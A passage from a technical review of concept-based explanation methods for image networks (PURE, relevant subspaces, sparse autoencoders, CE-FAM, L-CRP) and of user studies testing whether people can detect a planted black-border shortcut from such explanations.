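The activations for the dog under the sky are at distance 6 from those for the other dog but only 5.7 from those for the maze, so a clustering algorithm would put the two outdoor pictures together. The contributions for the two dogs are identical. An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues clusters activations from the channel's own layer, and irrelevant scenery can distort its clusters in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues found this with a channel for vegetation on the horizon, where boats and aeroplanes made the pictures seem more different than they were in the features the channel used.

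The PURE paper tested the method on the second-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. It evaluated the clusters with CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, which represents similar pictures by similar vectors. The example images were cropped to the part that drove the channel, and their CLIP distances were compared within and between clusters. PURE separated the images better than clustering by activations on all three networks, for every number of clusters from two to five. It came close to clustering the crops with DINOv2, a large image network used as a near-ideal visual comparison, which takes more computation.

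In the ResNet-50, splitting made the example images clearly more similar for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels, including one that responds to printed letters and to orcas. Most of the remaining channels, including one for coral, gained much less, which suggests that the one-channel assumption is a fair approximation for most of this layer.

The figure depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which may not match the network's. Channel 271 seems to respond to triangles, such as the sails of toy windmills and the ears of dogs. CLIP puts dogs and windmills in separate groups, although the channel may be encoding one concept. Dreyer and colleagues raise this question too, and it means that whether a channel counts as polysemantic depends partly on how similarity is judged.

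K-means also returns as many clusters as the user requests, so if the user requests two, it will split a channel that has one purpose and force three purposes into two groups. Because PURE chooses its 100 images by activation, it can miss a purpose that matters to the predictions but rarely produces the strongest activations. RelMax images would be a sensible substitute.

PURE works well with CRP when only one circuit is active in a photograph, because all the channel's relevance then belongs to one virtual neuron. Photographs that activate more than one circuit, such as one of a dog sitting in front of a maze, are harder. The formula allows a separate assignment at each position of the channel, but the published experiments don't test this.

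### Concepts as directions

A concept can also be a fixed mixture of channels, such as 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. Such a mixture is a direction in the space of activations, and a set of directions spans a subspace. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) shows how to send relevance through directions instead of channels.

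They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and then rotates them back. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix $U$, split into blocks $U_k$ with one block per concept:

$$\mathbf{h}_k = U_k^\top \mathbf{a}, \qquad \sum_k U_k \mathbf{h}_k = \mathbf{a}$$

The second equation holds because $UU^\top$ is the identity, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The backward pass, however, now goes through the concepts $\mathbf{h}_k$. Let $c_i = R_i / a_i$ be the relevance of channel $i$ per unit of activation, with $c_i = 0$ for inactive channels. The basic LRP rule gives concept $k$ the relevance

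$$R_k = (U_k^\top \mathbf{a})^\top (U_k^\top \mathbf{c})$$

and passes $a_i (U_k U_k^\top \mathbf{c})_i$ of it on to channel $i$. Summed over all concepts, these amounts come to $a_i c_i$, which is the channel's original relevance.

Take two channels with activations 4 and 3 and relevances 8 and −3, so that $\mathbf{c} = (2, -1)$. For the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation is $2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8$ and the matching value for $\mathbf{c}$ is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so the relevance is 1.92. The full account is:

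| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary relevance | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Part through direction (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| Part through direction (0.8, −0.6) | 7.04 | −3.96 | 3.08 |

Ordinary LRP continues below this layer, so each direction gets its own heatmap, and the heatmaps add up to the LRP map. CRP with single channels is the special case in which $U$ leaves the activations unrotated. When relevance is measured by channel, one concept supports the class and the other opposes it, but both support it when relevance is measured along the two directions. Every rotation decomposes the relevance equally exactly, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which directions are the concepts, and Chormai and colleagues need a further criterion to choose them.

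They propose two. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the directions with the highest average relevance for a class. The solution is the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{c}^\top + \mathbf{c}\mathbf{a}^\top]$$

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) on uncentred data uses $\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top$, so it finds directions with large activations even if the network ignores them. The difference is the same as between RelMax and ActMax. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole space into several subspaces. Its objective favours subspaces that are extremely relevant in some images and penalises solutions in which one subspace has nearly all the relevance. The objective has no closed-form solution, so DRSA starts with a random rotation and improves it step by step.

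### Does a direction explain more than a channel?

The main tests used 50 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images per class and activations from 20 random positions in each image. A further test used a ResNet-18 and seven classes of scenes. To score a subspace, Chormai and colleagues computed its heatmap, removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the image in order of relevance, filled the gaps from the surroundings and recorded how fast the class score fell. Lower numbers are better. With LRP as the underlying method, the results included:

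| Heatmap through | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Four subspaces fitted to activations | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
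| Four DRSA subspaces | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

One well-chosen direction captured much more of VGG-16's evidence for a class than the best single channel did. This is the clearest evidence here against treating channels as the natural units, although the gap for ResNet-18 is well within the margin of error. The comparison is slightly unfair to CRP because the baseline uses one channel for the whole class, while a CRP user would rank the channels for each photograph and look at several.

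For this VGG-16, the heatmap through one direction was better than the full heatmap through all channels. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full heatmap also contains inhibitory signals, which hide some mildly relevant features. With Shapley values instead of LRP, the full heatmap was better.

The last three rows use a different procedure, which removes patches for all four subspaces in parallel. Even four random subspaces score far better than the full map, so these rows are best compared with one another. Fitting to relevance instead of activations makes a modest difference for VGG-16 and none for NFNet-F0. Subspaces also score better under this procedure when they highlight different places. For photographs of basketball, DRSA separated the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball, and it scored best on zebras, where shape, stripes and surroundings are in different places. Separating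 the colour of the flicker's red stripe from its shape would improve the score little, because both are in the same place.

DRSA can also find concepts that several classes share. Chormai and colleagues extracted eight subspaces from photographs of six kinds of butterfly. One responded to white dots and was typical of both monarchs and admirals, and another responded only to the monarchs' orange and black pattern.

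For the class "carton", one of four subspaces captured the Chinese watermark. Its relevance distinguished images with the watermark from those without in 90.9% of pairs, against 84.2% for the best cluster from SpRAy. Chormai and colleagues then corrected the class score by subtracting whatever relevance this subspace had above its usual level:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}) - \max\left(0,\ R_k(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\right)$$

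The researchers compared "carton" with four classes that the network often confuses with it, and pasted watermarks into a quarter of the photographs from those four. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 points, and retraining the last layer on altered images recovered 4.8 points. The subtraction requires no retraining and changes only one class score, so it would not harm the network's recognition of pumas, as deleting channel 361 would.

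The user has to choose how many subspaces to use and learn them for each class or group of classes. With four subspaces in a layer of 512 channels, each has 128 dimensions, so a single subspace can hold more than one concept. A layer also can't have more orthogonal directions than channels.

### More concepts than channels

That limit matters if networks use superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Several methods therefore learn concept directions from the activations without requiring them to be orthogonal.

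CRAFT, a 2023 method by Thomas Fel and colleagues, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns in varying amounts, with no negative values in either the patterns or the amounts. Each pattern is therefore easy to read as a list of ingredients, unlike a direction such as $(0.8, -0.6)$, which subtracts one channel from another. CRAFT finds concepts without labels, locates them in an image and illustrates them with examples. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) object in *CE-FAM* that people must still put the concepts into words, which is also true of CRP.

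Sparse autoencoders learn a far larger vocabulary. They rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mathbf{v}_j$ are learned directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the reconstruction error. Training keeps most of the $a_j$ at zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing.

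Relevance can be conditioned on CRAFT's patterns or on such features, as it can on channels, but the reconstruction error needs its own share. Suppose the activations are $(5, 2)$ and the score is twice the first minus the second, which is 8. An autoencoder with no constant term reconstructs the activations as 3 units of $(1, 0)$ plus 2 units of $(0.6, 0.8)$, or $(4.2, 1.6)$, leaving an error of $(0.8, 0.4)$. The first feature contributes $3 \times 2 = 6$ to the score and the second contributes $2 \times (1.2 - 0.8) = 0.8$. The remaining 1.2 comes from the error and belongs to no concept. If an explanation leaves the error out, its heatmaps no longer add up to the LRP map.

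*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information across them. CLIP scores how well an image fits a text by comparing the directions of their vectors. The autoencoder has 30,000 features, of which 64 are active for any image. A feature's contribution to a score $y$ is its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, $a_j\, \partial y / \partial a_j$. This approximates how much the score would drop without the feature.

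CLIP normalises its vectors, so doubling the whole activation vector leaves the score unchanged. The contributions of all the features, the constant and the error must therefore add up to zero, which means they are not shares of the score. They are still useful for ranking features. When Dreyer and colleagues deleted features in order of contribution, the area under the curve of CLIP's score was 16.8 (lower is better). It was 20.0 for Logit Lens, which ignores how active a feature is in the image, and about 25 for a random order. They also found hundreds of features that CLIP unexpectedly relied on, many connected with ambiguous words, compound nouns or writing in the picture.

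Ranking by activation alone is simpler but riskier. *Mammo-SAE*, for example, is a study of a breast-imaging network.

*Mammo-SAE* (2025) ranks its autoencoder features by their mean activation over images that contain a given finding, such as a mass, and calls the result a relevance score. A feature that is strongly active in every mammogram would rank high, whether or not the network used it to detect masses.

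### Tracing an autoencoder feature back to the image

In a vision transformer, the place where a feature is active can also be misleading, because each patch contains information from the others. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, address this with CaFE, a method that combines LRP with sparse autoencoders. CaFE runs a version of LRP adapted to attention backward from one feature's activation, through the autoencoder and the transformer, to the image patches. In one photograph, a feature they call "despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

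To test the method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster with CaFE's ranking than when they inserted the most active patches first. LRP also did better in this test than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a variant of SHAP. They then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that were active in a different place from the patches that caused the activity were rare in the early layers, but made up about 14% of those inspected in layer 22. This judgement is subjective. The method also needs a separate forward and backward pass for every feature.

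CaFE explains what stimulated a feature, as a CRP heatmap does when propagation starts at a channel. It doesn't show how much the feature contributed to a prediction, but Dreyer and colleagues calculate those contributions for CLIP. Together, the two methods provide both parts of a CRP explanation for autoencoder features.

The same group extended the approach in 2026. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, take as their unit the vector of all channels at one position, whereas CRP takes one channel at all positions. For convolutional networks they replace LRP with a rule that divides credit among the positions below. If a vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the sum of contributions $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$, position $i$ gets the share

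$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

With contributions of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to the vector $(3, 4)$, the shares are 9/25 and 16/25. For transformers, they keep the adapted LRP. They also graph how concepts in one layer influence concepts in the next, much like CRP's composition graphs. In insertion and deletion tests, Integrated Gradients gave the most faithful connections.

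Kim and colleagues criticise CRP for depending on a class score and for often needing a predefined dictionary of concepts. The first criticism is fair for CRP's usual explanations, which describe one class at a time. The second is hard to accept, because CRP uses the network's own units and needs no list of concepts.

### Concepts with names

CE-FAM, by Kuroki and Yamasaki, starts from words instead. It attaches a small network to an image classifier and trains that network to reproduce CLIP's vector for each image from the classifier's activations. A user can then type any concept, such as "wheel", and the small network scores how well the image matches that concept. The gradient of this score gives each channel a weight, and the weighted sum of the channels shows where the concept is in the image.

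They compared these regions with the outlines in Broden, the labelled dataset behind Network Dissection. Their two rivals, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, assign concepts to single channels. On the accuracy measure that Kuroki and Yamasaki introduce, where higher is better, the results for a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.327 | 0.265 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.334 |
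| WWW | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.296 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
| CE-FAM | 0.459 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.375 | 0.361 |

Combining channels helped most with objects. For colours, the best single channels did clearly better than the mixtures, so the one-channel assumption may hold better for simple properties than for complex ones.

To measure a concept's contribution, CE-FAM replaces the channels most important to it with an average value, one after another, and records how far the class probability falls. Two concepts may depend on the same channels, so the same drop can count towards both, and the contributions need not add up to a fixed total. Relevance can't flow through the extra network either, because the classifier doesn't use it to make predictions. The weights could serve as a direction in the sense of Chormai and colleagues, but the concept would still be a wheel as CLIP represents it, which may differ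 from how the classifier represents one.

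## The black-border study: what people could tell from the explanations

Achtibat and colleagues, who knew the method well, interpreted the explanations of the flicker, the safe and the remote control themselves. In September 2022 they ran a study to find out whether people with no background in AI could use such explanations too. For each prediction, participants had to say whether a black border around the image had influenced it.

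### Two networks and a border

Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet. In the training data for the first copy, only images from 30 randomly chosen classes had a black border, so the border was a clue to the class. For the second copy, the control network, every training image had the border, which made it useless as a clue. The border was 9 pixels wide and covered about 15% of each 224 by 224 pixel image.

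The test images for both networks came from the same 30 classes, and all had the border. Participants therefore couldn't find the answer in the photograph and had to rely on the explanation.

To check that the border network had learned the shortcut, the researchers cropped the border off the images and ran both networks again. The logit for the target class fell by 31.2% on average in the border network and by 0.3% in the control network. This test doesn't involve LRP or any other explanation method, so it gives the study an independent way to check participants' answers. Participants saw only clear cases, in which cropping lowered the border network's logit by at least 20% and changed the control network's by less than 2%. How people would judge a border with a small effect is unknown.

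The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups of 25, one for each explanation method. Each person saw 14 explanations, 7 from each network, and answered yes or no. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations from 0 to 9.

Four of the groups saw one heatmap per image, made with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM or LRP. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of features.28, each with a conditional heatmap, a masked copy of the photograph, masked reference images and a short text label.

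### Accuracy, confidence and clarity

The averages, in per cent with their standard errors, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9 ± 3.4 | 76.1 ± 1.7 | 64.1 ± 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 ± 3.4 | 70.5 ± 1.8 | 64.9 ± 1.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 ± 2.7 | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| LRP | 56.6 ± 2.9 | 74.3 ± 1.3 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 1.6 |

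Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average participant got about 11 of the 14 answers right with CRP, 9 with Grad-CAM and 7 with Integrated Gradients. The comparison with LRP is the most informative because CRP divides up the same kind of relevance. Presenting that relevance by channel, with examples and labels, raised accuracy by 24 percentage points.

Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. This was ordinary planning if they calculated the number beforehand, but if they kept adding participants until the differences became significant, the reported p-values are too low. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case, because every comparison with CRP had a p-value below 0.0008.

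The CRP group recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and correctly rejected 72.6% of those in which it didn't. The figures for Grad-CAM were 74.9% and 52.6%, and for Integrated Gradients 53.7% and 49.7%. With every method, people were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out, partly because some heatmaps put a disproportionate amount of relevance on the border even for the control network. A question that mentions a border may also encourage people to say yes.

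False alarms matter more in practice than they did in the study, where half of the predictions depended on the border. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 predictions depend on a border. At the CRP group's rates, people would flag about 45 of these, along with about 260 of the other 950, so only about one in seven flagged predictions would actually depend on the border.

SHAP may have done poorly because it altered the image one superpixel at a time. The border ran through many superpixels, so each alteration left most of it in place. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly because its maps were noisy. People who saw those maps were the most confident, at 77.0%, but performed no better than chance. Their lead in confidence over the CRP group is smaller than the standard error, so the safer conclusion is that confidence did not track accuracy. The Grad-CAM group came second in accuracy but last in confidence.

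Clarity ratings did not track accuracy either. The two methods with the highest accuracy got the lowest ratings, and CRP came last, though only negligibly below Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed some participants.

Every group was given an explanation, so the study has no baseline. That is a smaller defect here than in most such studies, because the design fixes the success rate of an uninformed guess. A baseline is usually worth having because a poor explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 participants, in which some saw no explanation and others saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the network. Those who saw the maps were worse at predicting the network's decisions than those who saw no explanation.

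### Four heatmaps, reference images and labels

The CRP group had reference images, labels and heatmaps split by channel. Any of these may have helped, and the study's design doesn't separate their effects. If a label mentioned a frame or a dark edge, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at a heatmap.

MILAN, whose suggested labels the researchers corrected by hand, looks for a description $d$ that suits a set of example regions $E$ and is not too generic. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the paper that introduced it, gives the score as

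$$\log p(d\,|\,E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d\,|\,E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability of that description for any neuron. MILAN estimates both from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons and channels. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose $p(d\,|\,E)$ is 0.10 for "animals" and 0.08 for "dog faces", while $p(d)$ is 0.05 for "animals" and 0.001 for "dog faces". Their scores are −1.70 and −1.14, so MILAN chooses "dog faces", although people would describe these regions as "animals" slightly more often.

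MILAN can fail badly on unfamiliar material. In the paper's examples of failure, it labels brass instruments as noodle dishes, gives vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", or describes the surroundings of the highlighted region instead of the region itself. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods for describing neurons in words, notes that MILAN is less useful on other tasks because it depends on one collection of human descriptions.

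Describing the surroundings would be an especially bad error in the label for a channel that responds to a border, because the label would name whatever the photograph shows. Correcting it would be reasonable, but the people who made the corrections had designed the experiment and knew what participants were looking for. Some of the CRP group's success may therefore come from the researchers' knowledge.

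The study could have settled this with more groups, one seeing only the four conditional heatmaps, another the heatmaps with reference images, and a third the full display. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) used a similar design for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then derive their answer from them. Lay participants worked with no explanation, with concepts, with concepts they could correct, or with correctable concepts and heatmaps. Half of the eight groups had an accurate model and half an inaccurate one.

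Studies can also reduce differences in presentation. *VisionLogic* (2025) compared its explanations with those of CRAFT and another concept-based method, ACE, marking the regions for all three with bounding boxes. A similar border study could have given the LRP group four pictures per image too, for example by adding heatmaps for three other classes.

### Knowing what to look for

Participants learned about the border from the instructions. Someone auditing a real network usually has no such hint. Achtibat and colleagues say future studies should examine the effects of this prior knowledge and of differences in participants' training.

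An independent experiment had already shown how much a hint can matter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to recommend using each of several networks that classify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the networks relied on an artifact the researchers had planted: a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the artifact to other images made these networks switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

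The researchers warned one group about possible artifacts and did not warn the other. Participants saw either the network's predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: gradient heatmaps, TCAV scores or the most influential training images. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group. Only TCAV helped the warned group, and only when the artifacts were plainly visible.

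This agrees with the border study where the two overlap, because in both, people with a known, visible artifact in mind did better with concepts than with heatmaps. The result for the unwarned group is harder to apply to CRP. TCAV can test only for a concept that the user supplies, so it can hardly help someone who suspects nothing. CRP displays the most relevant channels without the user having to name a concept, and Pahde and colleagues noticed the letter "L" on the X-rays that way. However, they are specialists and chose where to look. Repeating the border study with an open question, such as "What did the network rely on?", could show whether lay people can do the same.

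*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a numerical score for how well a method can expose unknown artifacts, and reaches the more positive conclusion that some methods may succeed. But explanations can differ measurably without a person noticing the difference or knowing what it means.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies with heatmaps, describes heatmaps as valuable for detecting bias but reports that they can strengthen confirmation bias. In one study, AI experts stopped looking for further bugs after a few examples had shown them an apparent fault. Four channels with convincing labels could also lead people to stop looking too soon.

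The choice of artifact also limits the conclusion. Nothing else occupies the edge of the picture, so in principle knowing where the relevance lies is enough to tell whether the network used the border. The study therefore doesn't test CRP's distinctive claimed ability to separate features in the same place, such as the colour and shape of the flicker's red stripe. A tint over the whole object would be a better test, because ordinary heatmaps would mark the object whether the network used the tint or the shape, while CRP might show separate channels for the two.

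### Other studies of concepts

An earlier study had also found that concepts helped people more than heatmaps did. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by the developers of TCAV with photographs that had a caption at the bottom, such as a cab with the word "cab". Some networks used the object and others used the caption, and 50 people had to say which. Only 52% were right with heatmaps, but with TCAV scores people were almost always right. The scores almost gave the answer away, since they measured how important the object and the caption each were.

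The advantage nearly disappeared on a harder task. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people on a network that recognises scenes. Each explanation listed named concepts with weights. For "bedroom", a bed might add 4.2 points and a coffee table might subtract 1.5. Participants marked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and a program added up the weights for four classes. They then guessed which class the network had predicted.

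People were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Another group, which saw only ten example images for each class, was right 60.0% of the time. Results varied so much between people that these differences mean little. The lists also took longer to use, with a median of 17.4 seconds per photograph for 8 concepts and 46.2 seconds for 32, compared with 11.6 seconds for the examples. The share of visible concepts that people recognised fell from 72% with 8 concepts to 57% with 32.

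These explanations had no heatmaps, and their concepts came from a labelled dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about CRP's calculations. But it suggests that example images can be nearly as useful as an explicit list of concepts, which gives reason to suspect that the reference images contributed much to the result in the border study. It also supports showing only a few channels, since the CRP group found the display unclear even with four.

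*ConEx* (2026) measures something separate, whether different people see the same concept in a set of reference images. Each of its 58 participants sees an image with one concept highlighted and chooses the matching set from five sets of example images. Participants also describe each concept they recognise in one or two words, and the researchers calculate how similar the descriptions are. This would be a useful test for names such as "dots" and "animal on branch", which came from the small team that developed CRP.

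Later experiments in *ConEx*, in *VisionLogic*, and by Furby measured agreement about concepts, skill at predicting a network's answer, and the performance of people and models working together. None of these is what the border study measured, so the experiments can't confirm or contradict its figure of 80.9%.

### A language model writes the explanation

If people find CRP's display unclear, a written summary might help. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, pass CRP's results for a VGG-16 to GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images. It does the work in three steps:

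1. For each of the five most relevant channels, it looks at the reference images and their heatmaps and names the visual pattern they share.
2. It compares this name with the channel's heatmap on the photograph, and explains how the pattern appears there and what it has to do with the predicted class.
3. It combines the five texts into a short summary in plain language, without seeing any images again.

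The second step uses fixed categories. The pattern may be present in the photograph, resemble something in it, or only tend to occur with something in it. The network may have recognised the predicted object, a part of it, something that usually appears with it, or something unrelated. An unrelated object might point to a fault in the network.

For a photograph of a lizard, the summary lists lizards, elongated shapes, green leaves or stems, scaly texture and circular holes, and links the holes to the animal's eye. The summary is far easier to read than five rows of pictures, but it introduces several new kinds of error.

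In the lizard summary, the lizard concept has 40.62% of the relevance and the other four concepts have 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14%. These add up to exactly 100%, so they are evidently shares of the five channels' combined relevance, not of the whole layer's. A reader will probably think the five concepts account for the entire prediction, although most of the layer's relevance may belong to other channels, as it did for the tabby cat.

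A language model can also supply reasons that played no part in the network's prediction. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one relevant channel has reference images of matchsticks and other wooden sticks, and its heatmap marks the French fries. GPT-4o correctly explains that fries are often served with cheeseburgers, but CRP's results show only that a channel for parallel sticks contributed to the score. The language model added the association with a meal. It could also mistake a watermark on a photograph of a safe for the manufacturer's name, and so present a shortcut as a sensible reason.

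The instructions add to this risk by having the model treat a pattern as irrelevant to the prediction if it doesn't appear in the photograph in any form. But the program selected the channel because its relevance was high, so a missing pattern more likely means that the name is wrong. The third step can't correct a wrong name that passes the second, because it uses only text. A newer language model would probably name patterns more accurately, but it would still be limited to what the pictures and numbers show.

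To evaluate the texts, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The volunteers agreed that the name described a common pattern in the reference images in 78% of cases, but that it matched the highlighted part of the photograph in only 61%. They rated the summaries helpful 75% of the time, and more helpful than the separate descriptions 33% of the time.

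Explanations of the top-ranked channel were rated useful in 92% of answers, compared with 56 to 58% for each of the other four channels. Either the lower-ranked channels are harder to interpret, or the language model has more trouble finding a plausible explanation for them.

These figures measure approval by volunteers who could compare the text with the pictures but could not check it against the network. No comparison group saw CRP's results without the text. In the border study, people gave their highest confidence ratings to a method that left them guessing, so a rating of "helpful" is weak evidence that anyone understood the prediction better.

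## Object detectors, DNA sequences and transformers

Almost all the results so far come from convolutional networks that assign one label to a whole photograph. CRP needs a score to start from, units to mask, and a propagation rule for every operation in the network. An object detector produces many scores for one picture, a network that processes DNA sequences has no pictures for a person to look at, and a transformer uses operations on which LRP's proportional rule fails.

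### Starting from one box or one mask

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class. A segmentation network gives every pixel a score for every class and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) say in *Explaining What Machines See* that research on explaining detectors is still scarce. Ordinary heatmaps also help less for these networks, because the heatmap for a detected horse often just repeats the outline the network has already drawn.

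Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, adapted CRP to both tasks and called the result L-CRP. They changed only the start of the backward pass. To explain why box $k$ got the class $y$, they set

$$R^L_{(b,c)}(\mathbf{x}|\theta) = \delta_{bk}\,\delta_{cy}\,f_{(b,c)}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $b$ numbers the boxes and $c$ the classes. Only one score is left, and the hidden masks then work as they do for a classifier. The four coordinates get no relevance, so L-CRP can show why the network called something a horse but not why it drew the box where it did.

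For segmentation, the start covers all the pixels that the network assigned to the class:

$$R^L_{(p,q,c)}(\mathbf{x}|\theta) = \delta_{cy}\,f_{(p,q,c)}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}_{(p,q)}(\mathbf{x}|y)$$

The last factor is 1 at pixels where $y$ has the highest score and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three pixels score 5, 4 and 1 for "horse" and 2, 3 and 6 for "grass". The network labels the first two as horse, so the backward pass for "horse" starts with relevances of 5, 4 and 0. The user can also restrict the starting pixels to a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus.

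Dreyer and colleagues tried L-CRP on two segmentation networks, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They repeated the channel-flipping test and added a comparison missing from the original VGG-16 experiment, ranking channels by gradient or by activation. The scores below, where higher is better, measure how far the output fell as they set the top-ranked channels to zero, averaged over several layers and 100 predictions.

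| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Ranking by activation came last on all four networks. It is especially unsuited to pictures with several objects, since the most active channels may be responding to the rider when the prediction being explained is the horse. The plain gradient did much better. It beat the epsilon rule on DeepLabV3+ and the z-plus rule on both segmentation networks, so whether LRP is better than simpler rankings depends on the network and the rule.

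The relevance was also spread over many channels. Dreyer and colleagues consider the gamma rule a good compromise between faithfulness and simplicity in most of their experiments. With that rule, accounting for 80% of the relevance took between 18.1% and 41.0% of the channels, depending on the network. In a layer of 512 channels, 18.1% is about 93 channels. With activation, the range was 45.9% to 68.3%.

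### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

With a box or mask for the object, a program can measure how much of a channel's relevance lies outside it. Dreyer and colleagues call this the channel's context score:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(\mathbf{x}_j)\, \bar{m}_{(p,q)}(\mathbf{x}_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(\mathbf{x}_j)}$$

Here $a^+$ is the positive relevance in the conditional heatmap for channel $i$, and $\bar{m}$ is 1 in the background and 0 on the object. Suppose a channel has 8 points of positive relevance in one photograph, 6 of them in the background, and 4 points in another, 1 of them in the background. Its score is the average of 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.5. Bounding boxes usually contain some background in their corners, so the score will tend to be too low for detectors.

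A channel can have different scores for different classes. One channel of YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture that appears in blankets, in the feathers of birds and in the water around boats, which is background rather than part of the object.

To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds with noise, gray or random colours and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. A drop from 4 to 1, for example, counts as a change of 0.75. Channels with high context scores should be the most sensitive. The table shows how well this held for context scores computed from different kinds of map. The deviations are listed in the order UNet, DeepLabV3+, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and lower is better.

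| Map | Correlation, % | Deviation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional heatmap | 69.4 | 19.8, 18.0, 15.7, 16.7 |
| Relevance within the hidden layer | 66.8 | 21.2, 19.4, 21.9, 16.9 |
| Activation | 65.1 | 47.6, 35.5, 37.7, 41.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7 | 27.8, 24.1, 25.9, 23.1 |

Activation maps greatly overstate the role of the background. In a photograph of several giraffes, a channel for their spotted skin is active on all of them, including those outside the box being explained. But the conditional heatmap is only slightly better than the hidden layer's coarse grid of relevance, which can be computed without a masked backward pass. The test is also partly circular, because it measures changes in relevance rather than in the detections.

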